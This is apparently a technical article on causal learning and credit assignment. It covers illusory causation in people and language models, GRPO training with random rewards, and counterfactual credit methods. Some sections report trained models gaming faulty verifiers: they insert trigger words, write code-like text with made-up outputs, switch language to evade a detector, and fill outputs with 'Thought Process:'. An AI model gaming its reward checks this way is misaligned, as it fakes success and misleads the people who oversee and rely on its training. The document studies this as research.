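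$$
\frac{P(\text{link} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{no link} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{link})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{no link})} \times \frac{P(\text{link})}{P(\text{no link})}
$$

On their account, people call an event a coincidence when it favors a link but not strongly enough to overcome low prior odds.

Suppose the export fails one night when the agent doesn't clear the cache, and succeeds the next night after the agent clears it. The learner knows nothing about the usual success rate and, if there is a link between clearing the cache and success, considers every causal power from 0 to 1 equally likely. These two results are then twice as probable with a link as without one. If the learner began with odds of 1 to 20 in favor of a link, the odds are now 1 to 10, so coincidence is still much more likely.

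If the learner already knows the usual success rate $q$, the failure on the night without clearing is no evidence about the link, and the success after clearing multiplies the odds of a link by $(1+q)/2q$. This factor is 1.125 when the success rate is 80% and 10.5 when it is 5%, so a single success is good evidence only when success is otherwise rare.

In *Base-rate expectations modulate the causal illusion*, Blanco and Matute (2019) give the example of a drug after which three of ten patients recover. Most people would think it useless against flu but impressive against cancer, because they know how often each disease goes away by itself. In the first experiment, participants tested whether a useless chemical gave alien eggs a mutation. Some first learned that 70% of eggs developed the mutation naturally. They rated the chemical 33.1 on average, compared with 50.6 among those without this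 training. In a second experiment, people who had learned to expect a low natural rate showed a stronger causal illusion.

By the same reasoning, a short record with zero contingency is only weak evidence against a causal link. The 25 nights of the export job are 0.84 times as probable with a link between clearing the cache and success as without one. If a learner starts with even odds of a link and considers only helpful effects, its average estimate of the causal power is 0.25 before the 25 nights and about 0.17 after them. A rating of 17 on a scale from 0 to 100 would then be reasonable. This does not justify the students' ratings, because after 288 patients the estimate should be close to zero.

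### How much the rating scale adds

The usual scale runs from 0 ("not effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, identify three ways this could inflate the average rating. People who suspect a drug is harmful cannot give a negative number. Many people avoid the ends of a scale, and the correct answer here, "not effective", is at one end. Random answers also average 50, whereas they would average 0 on a scale from −100 to 100.

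To measure the inflation, the researchers showed people a light and an electric shock that were unrelated. They avoided a medical story because it might lead people to expect a benefit. Half the participants used the usual scale, and half used one that ran from "definitely prevents shock" to "definitely causes shock".

| Frequency of both light and shock | Mean on the one-sided scale | Mean on the two-sided scale |
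|---|---|---|
| 75% | 56.8 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 43.0 | 17.0 |

The criticism is largely right about the size of the illusion. When both events occurred half the time, more than half of the apparent illusion disappeared on the two-sided scale. But the remaining 17 points were clearly above zero, and random answers or a dislike of extremes would not produce a positive average on that scale.

People in that experiment estimated the frequencies almost correctly. They expected 53 shocks in 100 observations with the light on and 47 with it off; the true figure was 50 for both. Ng and colleagues conclude that people can learn both rates and still fail to combine them properly. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* describes research in which people assumed an additional mechanism, which let them keep believing in an effect even though the data showed none.

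### From the laboratory to superstition

García-Arch and colleagues cite several studies in which people with stronger illusions in such tasks also held more superstitious, paranormal or pseudoscientific beliefs. The same error could produce both, but the correlation has other possible explanations. Someone who tends to choose high numbers could score high on both measures. In some versions of the task, participants also decide who gets the drug, and believers tend to give it more often, which exposes them to more misleading evidence.

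The laboratory task also leaves out much of what sustains a folk belief. Participants judge an unfamiliar drug within about an hour, without friends or relatives telling them it works. But the experiments do show that people can form a false causal belief from accurate records alone.

Such a belief can also interfere with later learning. Chow and colleagues describe an experiment by Yarritu, Matute and Luque in which people first judged a bogus treatment. Those who came to believe strongly in it then had trouble learning that a different treatment worked.

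### Language models on the same task

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave a written version of the medicine task to three language models released in 2024. They generated 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, in which recovery was equally common with and without the medicine, and asked for a rating from 0 to 100 with no explanation. The average rating was 75.7 for GPT-4o-Mini, 40.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o-Mini never answered zero, while Gemini did about a fifth of the time. Ratings for invented drugs were no lower than for real ones, so knowledge of real medicines does not explain the result.

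Carro and colleagues count any answer above zero as an illusion, which is too strict for a list of 20 or 30 patients. All three averages are still well above 25, where the ideal learner described earlier would start. The task also used a one-sided scale, and the instruction to answer with only a number kept the models from writing out the four counts.

The researchers did not test people. In the one list they print, 26 of 32 patients took the medicine, and half of each group recovered. With similar frequencies, Shankar and colleagues' participants gave a mean rating of 43.5, close to Claude's average and far below GPT-4o-Mini's. The comparison is rough because the models saw many different lists and the midpoint of their scale was labeled "quite effective".

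The models did not always do worse than people. In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024) asked the same three models to write headlines for summaries of studies that had found only correlations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet implied causation in 17.5% of its headlines, Gemini in 28.9% and GPT-4o-Mini in 35.4%. Research on press releases written by people had found a rate of 22%.

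*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, up to GPT-5.2, with people. One task described 18 good and eight bad acts by members of a larger animal community, and nine good and four bad acts by members of a smaller one. Good acts made up the same share in both communities, so the contingency between membership and good behavior was zero. People chose a teammate from the smaller community 46% of the time, compared with 15% for the models on average and 12% for GPT-5.2.

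This gap probably overstates the models' error. If every rate of good behavior is equally likely beforehand, 18 good acts out of 26 imply an expected rate of 67.9%, while nine out of 13 imply 66.7%. The larger community is then a slightly better choice, and a learner that always took the better option would pick it every time. A follow-up test gives stronger evidence of error. The researchers removed two good acts from the larger community, which made the smaller one slightly better, but GPT-5.2 chose it only 31% of the time. When both communities had the same number of descriptions, GPT-5.2 usually preferred the one with the higher rate of good behavior. Like people in the medicine task, the models can use proportions, but sheer frequency distorts their judgments.

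In another task, people and models rated whether two events in an ambiguous story were connected, on a scale from 1 to 7. People averaged 4.3 and the models 5.4, with GPT-5.2 at 6.2. When the order of events counted against a connection, GPT-5.2's rating dropped to about 2.6, so its judgment responds to evidence.

Asking the models to reason step by step only partly reduced these errors. In the two-community task, the models still chose the smaller community 20 percentage points less often than people did. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested a wider range of judgment biases in four model families. No reasoning model was less biased than its counterpart without reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias.

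Models and people also differ when several causes are possible. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder tested more than 20 models on problems with two causes of one effect. Most models followed the stated causal rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the problem did not mention. Allowing for such causes can help a learner, because one of them may produce success when the behavior is absent.

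*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a bias that models share with adults. In experiments with a machine that lights up when certain objects are placed on it, language-model agents readily learned rules under which any one of the objects was enough, but failed when the rule required a combination. Cheng's formula likewise assumes that a behavior can produce success independently of the background. An agent with this bias could dismiss a disk check that helps only after a database restart, because it would see no benefit on nights when it ran the check alone.

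## What language models learn from random rewards

GRPO, the training method introduced earlier, compares several answers to the same question. These answers provide a small sample of successes with and without each of the language model's writing habits. If the rewards are unrelated to the answers, any credit a habit receives is a coincidence. Researchers have trained models with such rewards, and some of the models scored much better on math tests afterwards.

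### Group-relative advantage

For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and a verifier gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of the answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}
$$

Training then makes every token in an answer more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if it is negative. When $A_i$ is positive, training therefore reinforces a habitual phrase as much as the calculation that determined the answer.

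Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and a broken verifier rewards four of the answers at random. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each rewarded answer has an advantage of +1 and each of the others has an advantage of −1. Three of the eight answers contain the phrase "let's be careful here", which has no effect on the reward.

| Winners among the three answers with the phrase | Probability | Total advantage for the phrase | Success rate with the phrase | Success rate without it |
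|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/14 | +3 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 6/14 | +1 | 67% | 40% |
| 1 | 6/14 | −1 | 33% | 60% |
| 0 | 1/14 | −3 | 0% | 80% |

There are 70 ways to choose four winners out of eight, and five of them include all three answers that contain the phrase, which gives the 1/14 in the first row. The total advantage averages zero over all four rows, so the phrase's expected update is zero. But the total is never zero in any single group. When all three answers win, ΔP is 0.8 even though the phrase is useless, and training makes the phrase more probable.

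Over many groups, most of these coincidences cancel. After 100 groups like this one, the running total for the phrase has a standard deviation of about 15, compared with a maximum possible total of 300. Coincidental credit typically grows with the square root of the number of groups, while credit for a phrase that really helped would grow in proportion to the number of groups.

Drift of this kind can still make a habit permanent. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so once all eight answers contain the phrase, the phrase's total advantage is zero whatever the rewards are. Training can then make the phrase less likely only if the model sometimes leaves it out.

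### How clipping changes the average

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of answers, and it uses a method called clipping to keep them from going too far. Clipping compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. A typical limit is 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage no longer affects it, though a negative one still does. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, only a positive advantage affects it.

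With random rewards, positive and negative advantages are equally common, so their effects cancel on average while a token's probability is between the limits. Above the upper limit, only negative advantages affect the update, so the average update lowers the token's probability. Below the lower limit, only positive advantages do, so the average update raises it.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can favor existing habits. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, and a lower limit of 0.68, so it can get the upward push but never the downward one. The same is true of any token with a probability above about 0.83. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and its average update stays close to zero.

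### Training on coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open math model from Alibaba. They replaced the verifier with a coin flip, so each answer had a 50% chance of a reward of 1, regardless of content. They also tried several other rewards and tested the trained models on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems. The original model scored 49.4% on it before this training.

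| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 after 300 steps |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points |
| A coin flip | +21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 points |

Changing the probability of a reward to 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 gave similar gains at different speeds. With a probability of zero, training had no effect because every advantage was zero. Most models outside the Qwen family, including versions of Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo2, gained little from random rewards or got worse.

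Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its solutions as Python code, although it had no way to run the code. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Using code had no effect on the random reward, but on the benchmark, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Prompting the model to use code, or rewarding it for doing so, also raised its score.

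The spread of code explains only part of the gain. The model started with a score of 49.4%, with 65% of its answers in code. If every answer had used code and code answers had stayed as accurate as before, the score would have risen to 60.9%, just over half of the way to the 70.8% that the model reached.

The reported starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in this and similar papers with official and standardized evaluations, and argued that the papers had under-reported them. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives the reported score as 49.4% and the competing figure as 64.3%. If the model started at 64.3%, its gain would be about 6.5 points with random rewards and 14 with true ones. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a fixed format for prompts, sharply lowered the untrained model's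 score. They concluded that much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

### Three explanations

In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which makes the model's most likely behaviors even more likely. This would explain why the same training helps one model and harms another, since those behaviors may be good or bad for math.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues tested this by training the same model with and without clipping. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping did make the model's answers less varied, as the theory predicts, but scores rose both when variety increased and when it decreased. Clipping is therefore probably not necessary for the gains, though it could still contribute to them.

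Another explanation is that the test questions were in the model's training data. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. Llama3.1-8B did so in 3.8%. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem word for word. If Qwen had memorized the older test, random rewards could have made it better at recalling the answers. When the researchers trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic problems, true rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards did not.

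Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the network. As they trained the Qwen model with rewards for wrong answers, it found the correct MATH-500 answers easier to predict, but the full text of the problems and answers harder. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern. The researchers traced the recall mainly to layers 18–20, and could strengthen or weaken it by changing the activity of particular neurons. This is good evidence that misleading rewards can bring out memorized answers, although the researchers tracked predictability under rewards for wrong answers rather than random rewards.

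Memorization can't explain all the gains, because Shao and colleagues also saw gains from forcing the model to write code. Their results on AIME, a math competition, are consistent with both explanations. On the 2024 problems, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the true one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

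Chen and colleagues instead emphasize the strength of the starting model. A strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce one. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger model went from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of random reward, before training became unstable. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains.

The researchers' argument explains why random rewards might do less damage to a strong model, but not why they would improve it. If $n$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, true rewards give the correct answers a total credit of $n(G-n)/G$, before dividing by the standard deviation. The researchers calculate that random rewards reduce this credit by the same amount on average, so the average push toward correct answers is zero for both strong and weak models.

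### Which behaviors random reward can reach

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how the effect develops as a model learns. They took versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its original training and trained each one further with true or random rewards. They tested the models on newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

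An early version gained about half a point with either true or random rewards. A version from the end of the first training phase, which used mostly web text, started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards but only 4.3 with random ones. A version from soon after the start of the next phase, which used more carefully chosen text, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points with random rewards.

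Individual runs varied widely around that average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and accounted for most of the gain. The effect also varied across 12 versions from the second phase, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points for only three.

The researchers trained two versions of the model on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, to separate the effect of the learner from the effect of the answers. The later version gained 4.5 points from one set of answers and 13.7 from another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both versions.

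The prompt mattered too. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem. A model that started at 20.5% on real problems reached 68.5% in its best run. Without the instruction, its scores stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Random rewards seem to strengthen behavior that the model can already produce and that the prompt brings out.

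Drift would produce this kind of spread between runs, since each run reinforces different answers that happened to be rewarded. Drift could also raise the average. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5, so a few runs that happen to reinforce a useful habit can outweigh many that don't. Mao and colleagues don't settle on a mechanism, but suggest that the model may only be learning to produce correct answers more reliably.

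In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also consider the dispute unresolved, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memorization and the low starting score probably account for much of the gain on MATH-500, but the OLMo-2 results show that random rewards can sometimes help on new problems. A higher score after training is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends control runs with uninformative rewards.

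### Random and systematic verifier errors

Most verifiers are better than a coin flip but still make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. If the errors are random, their effect depends on

$$
J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}
$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of correct ones. A correct answer then earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The difference, $J$, is 0.5, so the signal is half as strong as with a perfect verifier. A verifier that flips a coin has a $J$ of zero. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

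Random errors mostly slow learning down. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Given the evidence of memorization, that result may overstate how well models tolerate noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of rewards reversed, although the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse, at that error rate ($J = 0.4$).

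Systematic errors depend on something in the answer, such as a word or a format, so a model can learn to trigger or avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it at the start of mostly sound solutions, and their accuracy improved but leveled off too low. The models trained with "python" wrote code-like text with made-up outputs. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a correct verifier.

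The outcome depends on whether answers containing the trigger tend to be correct. Egashira and colleagues measure this with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers containing it. In a group with four correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1, so a phrase that appears in two correct answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while common triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear before they did any harm.

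A verifier can be unsafe even if its error rate is low at the start. In one test, the verifier accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number. Accepting near misses on only one side halved the range of accepted errors but made the final results worse, probably because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives can teach odd habits too. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models kept improving at arithmetic because, unlike with false positives, an answer still had to be correct to earn a reward.

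These habits can outlast the error. When the researchers used a perfect verifier on one step in ten, the models that had plateaued recovered most of their accuracy. In most cases, the trigger still appeared in nearly every answer, because a perfect verifier does not penalize a harmless word that every answer contains.

Models also learn to exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which the verifier was a language model that tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

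### A verbal habit traced to its reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar habit in released models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, when the company found it was concentrated in a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

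The company then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked. This systematic error gave the words extra reward, so their spread was not a coincidence.

The training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also described a feedback loop in which outputs containing the words became training examples, which strengthened the habit. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found similar habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

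The evidence for this explanation is strong but observational. The company compared outputs that happened to contain the words with outputs that did not, and did not describe training a second model with only the suspect reward removed. A general fashion for goblins is an unlikely cause, because the words were concentrated in one personality and outputs containing them scored higher within the same tasks.

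OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did. The company added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the words.

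## Credit by asking what would have happened otherwise

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a useless step gets credit whenever the attempt succeeds. A learner could avoid this mistake by comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the step. Some methods estimate that alternative outcome from records of earlier runs. Others return a software agent to the point where it acted and have it try something else, which is impossible with animals or people.

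### Hindsight credit assignment

Eligibility traces give an action more credit the closer it came to the reward. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues proposed estimating an action's relevance from the outcome instead. As Pignatelli and colleagues point out, learning usually happens after an episode ends, when the learner already knows the result.

Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Let $h(a \mid s, u)$ be the probability that it took $a$ there, given that outcome $u$ followed. By Bayes' rule,

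$$
\frac{h(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(u \mid s, a)}{P(u \mid s)}
$$

The ratio is above 1 if the action makes the outcome more likely, below 1 if the action makes it less likely, and 1 if the action makes no difference. For clearing the cache in the original export job, the ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1.

The learner can calculate this ratio for every available action, so one episode can change the credit of actions the agent did not take. By contrast, averaging the returns after an action uses only the episodes that contain it.

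### COCOA

Counterfactual contribution analysis, or COCOA, builds on this method. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, designed it to measure whether the agent would still have reached the reward after another action. The contribution of action $a$ to a rewarding outcome $u$ is

$$
w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k \ge 1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid S_t=s, A_t=a)}{\sum_{k \ge 1} P(U_{t+k}=u \mid S_t=s)} - 1 = \frac{h(a \mid s,u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1
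$$

The sums run over all later steps $k$. If the outcome can occur only once, each sum is the probability that it occurs at some point.

Suppose the agent runs a disk check before the export on half of 200 nights.

| | Export succeeded | Export failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk check first | 95 | 5 | 95% |
| No disk check | 65 | 35 | 65% |

The success rate is 95% with the check and 80% overall, so the check's contribution to success is 0.95/0.80 − 1, or about +0.19. Working backward from the successes gives the same figure. The agent ran the check on 50% of all nights but on 59.4% of the successful ones (95 of 160), and 0.594/0.5 − 1 is about +0.19. The contribution of skipping the check is about −0.19. Multiplying the check's contribution by the average reward of 0.8 gives +0.15, the check's expected advantage over the agent's usual behavior.

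During training, the learner multiplies each later reward by the action's contribution to it. A reward that the action did not affect therefore adds nothing to the action's credit, however large the reward is.

### Spurious contributions

The 2019 method can use the later state in which the reward arrived as its outcome. This causes trouble because a state often contains traces of earlier actions that had nothing to do with the reward.

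Suppose the final state of the original export job includes a line showing whether the agent cleared the cache. The final state then identifies the action, so $h$ is either 1 or 0. The contribution of clearing is 1/0.8 − 1 = +0.25 after a night with clearing and 0/0.8 − 1 = −1 after a night without it. Over many successful nights, these values average 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0, but each night still makes clearing more or less probable, much as a random reward would. If the outcome is the reward instead of the final state, the contribution of clearing is zero every night.

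Meulemans and colleagues proved that when every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a simplified version of the state-based method is identical to REINFORCE, a basic training method that credits each action with all the reward that follows it. COCOA's estimates are right on average if the contributions are exact and the description of the outcome fully predicts the reward. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified setting, describing the outcome by its reward alone gives the least noisy estimates.

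One test of these methods used a corridor where an agent could pick up a key at the first step. The agent then collected apples worth varying amounts and, if it had the key, could open a door to a treasure. With 100 steps between key and door and contributions calculated exactly, the reward-based version of COCOA solved the task almost immediately. The state-based method did barely better than REINFORCE. Because the state recorded whether the agent had the key, this method also credited the decision about the key for the apples.

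COCOA also learned from fewer episodes than the other methods when neural networks had to estimate the contributions. As the researchers moved the door further away, its performance stayed fairly stable while the others' declined. But when they gave some apples the same value as the treasure, the reward-based version could no longer distinguish the two and did worse. A version that used learned features of the rewarding objects still did well.

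These were small environments with few actions. The network has to learn $h$ for a policy that keeps changing, and errors in $h$ can bias the credit. If every state has its own reward value, the reward carries as much information about past actions as the state does, and the spurious contributions can return.

### What a log can hide

These hindsight calculations are valid if the agent chooses its actions using only the recorded situation and independent chance. Without such an assumption, we may be unable to tell from a log of text, actions and outcomes even whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang's survey of credit assignment for language models proves this with a simple example.

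In the export job, a hidden fair coin determines whether the agent clears the cache. The text before the action is the same every night, and the export always succeeds. The coin also determines what would have happened if the agent had taken the other action, but nobody observes that outcome.

| Hidden coin | Logged action | Logged reward | Reward for the other action in world A | Reward for the other action in world B |
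|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Clear the cache | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | Leave it alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, clearing the cache would succeed every night, while leaving it alone would succeed only when the coin lands tails, so the average effect of clearing is 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. In world B, leaving the cache alone would succeed every night, while clearing it would succeed only when the coin lands heads, so the average effect of clearing is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2.

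The two worlds produce the same log, so a method that uses only the log must give the same answer for both, even with more nights of data. ΔP and COCOA's contribution are both zero, which is wrong in either world. In practice, the coin could be an alert that the agent saw but that is missing from the log.

An experimenter could reveal the difference by choosing the action at random, independently of the coin. Without such an experiment, a log supports a causal conclusion only under two conditions. Among runs with the same recorded situation, the choice of action must be unrelated to how either action would have turned out, and each action must have had some chance of being chosen.

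### Returning to the same point

Researchers can run this experiment within a single episode if they can save and restore the agent and its environment. They restore the state just before an action, have the agent take the original action, and let the episode run to the end. Then they restore the same state and do the same with an alternative action, keeping the other conditions the same. They repeat this and average the differences in reward to estimate the causal contrast. In the hidden-coin example, restoring the state also restores the coin, so the average would be +1/2 in world A and −1/2 in world B.

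Zhang's survey states when this average is unbiased, meaning that it has no systematic error:

- Both branches start from the same effective state, including anything the text does not show.
- The agent can take both actions in that state, and each has a consistent meaning.
- Both branches use the same later policy, time limit, verifier and rules for random events.
- The tested states and actions come from the distribution that the researchers want to draw conclusions about, and the alternatives come from a stated reference distribution.

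Researchers have to rerun the original action too, because a run that failed by bad luck will often succeed on a second try whatever the agent does. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls this kind of control a paired placebo.

### Sampled continuations

Zhang's survey covers 56 credit assignment methods for language models published from January 2024 through July 2026, plus 13 papers on closely related techniques. Twenty-one of the 56 methods are for reasoning within a single answer, 31 are for agents or mixed settings, and four are for teams of agents.

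Methods that sample continuations come closest to the restored-state comparison. The best known, VinePPO, has the model finish its answer several times from before a step and several times from after it. If three of eight continuations succeed from before the step and six of eight from after it, the step's credit is 6/8 − 3/8 = +0.375. This estimates the step's causal effect relative to the model's average behavior, as long as each continuation starts from an accurately restored state. The method is slow, especially for agents, because resetting a software environment can take seconds to minutes, and a live website may be impossible to reset.

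Chance can also make a useless step seem to matter. If the export succeeds 80% of the time with or without clearing the cache, two independent runs, one with the step and one without, will produce different results 32% of the time. Clearing the cache will seem to help in half of those cases and hurt in the other half.

*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this noise in agents that answer questions by searching a fixed set of documents. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token. The paper's method, TWICE, gives the alternative branch the same random numbers that the original run used after the two branches split. If the two actions are nearly equivalent, the branches will usually end the same way. Each branch is still an ordinary sample of the agent's behavior, so the average difference between them remains unbiased.

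To check the credit, the researchers estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 runs per decision. The table shows how often each method gave the wrong sign when that advantage was at least 0.05 above or below zero.

| Method | Credit with the wrong sign | Tokens generated in training, relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% | 1.0 |
| Comparing branches of a tree | 24.9% | 1.0 |
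| One alternative with independent luck | 21.7% | 1.7 |
| VinePPO | 18.6% | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 6.9% | 1.7 |

Better credit also led to better agents. A small Qwen model averaged 42.7% on seven question-answering benchmarks when trained with TWICE, compared with 37.4% when trained with GRPO. Giving GRPO twice as many attempts raised its score only to 38.1%, so extra computation does not explain most of the gain. However, the agents made at most eight search calls, and the shared luck is weaker when tools return different results each time.

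Restoring the text also does not restore the model's exact state. A language model stores intermediate calculations as it writes, but many studies discard these and feed the text back in, which produces slightly different numbers because of rounding. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect at tokens where the model's top two choices were close. Feeding the text back changed the sign of the credit, or moved it to or from zero, in 34–49% of the estimates that could be compared. Two identical reruns from the stored calculations disagreed in 9–23%.

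Few of these changes switched credit between positive and negative. The errors seemed to average out, so averages over many tokens are fairly safe, but it isn't safe to claim that a single token was decisive. Every disagreement disappeared when Matteson used software whose calculations don't depend on how the computer groups requests.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that researchers should measure how faithfully they restored the state before attributing a behavior to an agent's history. It finds that several methods already run alternatives from saved points or replayed text, but none reports this measurement.

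### Process reward models

A process reward model is a network that scores each step of a solution. Math-Shepherd, an early example, sampled continuations after each step and labeled the step correct if enough of them reached the right answer. A network trained on these labels can predict them for new solutions without running any continuations. This takes less compute, but the score is a proxy for the difference the step made to the outcome.

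Even if a learner could predict success perfectly, scoring each step by the prediction that follows it would give a high score to a useless step that came after a good one. To measure what the step changed, the learner has to subtract the prediction from before the step, as temporal-difference learning does.

AgentPRM, a method for agents, trains its scoring network with temporal-difference updates to avoid restarting the environment at every step. Its reported sample efficiency is eight times better than with labels from continuations. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) reports that such predictors can remain good at predicting returns overall while becoming less reliable at ranking actions, especially far from the end of a run. A low average prediction error is therefore weak evidence that the credit for early decisions is right.

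### Judgments by a language model

A language model can also read a finished run and grade each step. For example, CAPO has the model critique its own reasoning, and SWEET-RL trains a critic with access to the correct answer and the rest of the run. Zhang's survey treats such grades as proxies unless researchers have calibrated them against reruns or can justify causal conclusions from the logs.

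Some apparent successes of these judges are misleading. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34–76% of the faults in four categories that left the reply unchanged. But it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, because the request and reply were identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault in these categories and none of 100 clean runs. This is strong evidence that it could find these faults, though a fault may have no effect on the outcome.

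A judge can score well on existing tests of finding the decisive step by always naming the last step. *ReplayRCA* cites work by Naagarajan and Streif in which this answer was correct 67–96% of the time. On failures whose decisive step a replay could confirm, the same answer did no better than chance.

HCAPO, described in *RELACE* (2026), adapts hindsight credit assignment to language models. It scores actions using the known outcome and combines the result with credit for the whole run. The scores come from a language model's estimate of how likely the action was, so they are a proxy for the $h$ that actual runs would give. *GraphHCA* (2026) avoids this extra estimate, which took HCAPO about 10 seconds, because the hindsight ratio equals the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. For a disk check that raises the chance from 80% to 95%, the ratio is again about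 1.19. GraphHCA estimates these chances from a small group of sampled runs, so its credit is only as reliable as those estimates.

### Shapley values

Some steps help only in combination, so testing them one at a time can be misleading. Suppose an export succeeds 40% of the time with neither a database restart nor a disk check, 40% with either one alone, and 90% with both. Leaving either step out of the full routine lowers the success rate by 50 percentage points. Those two drops add up to 100 points, although the two steps together raised the rate by only 50.

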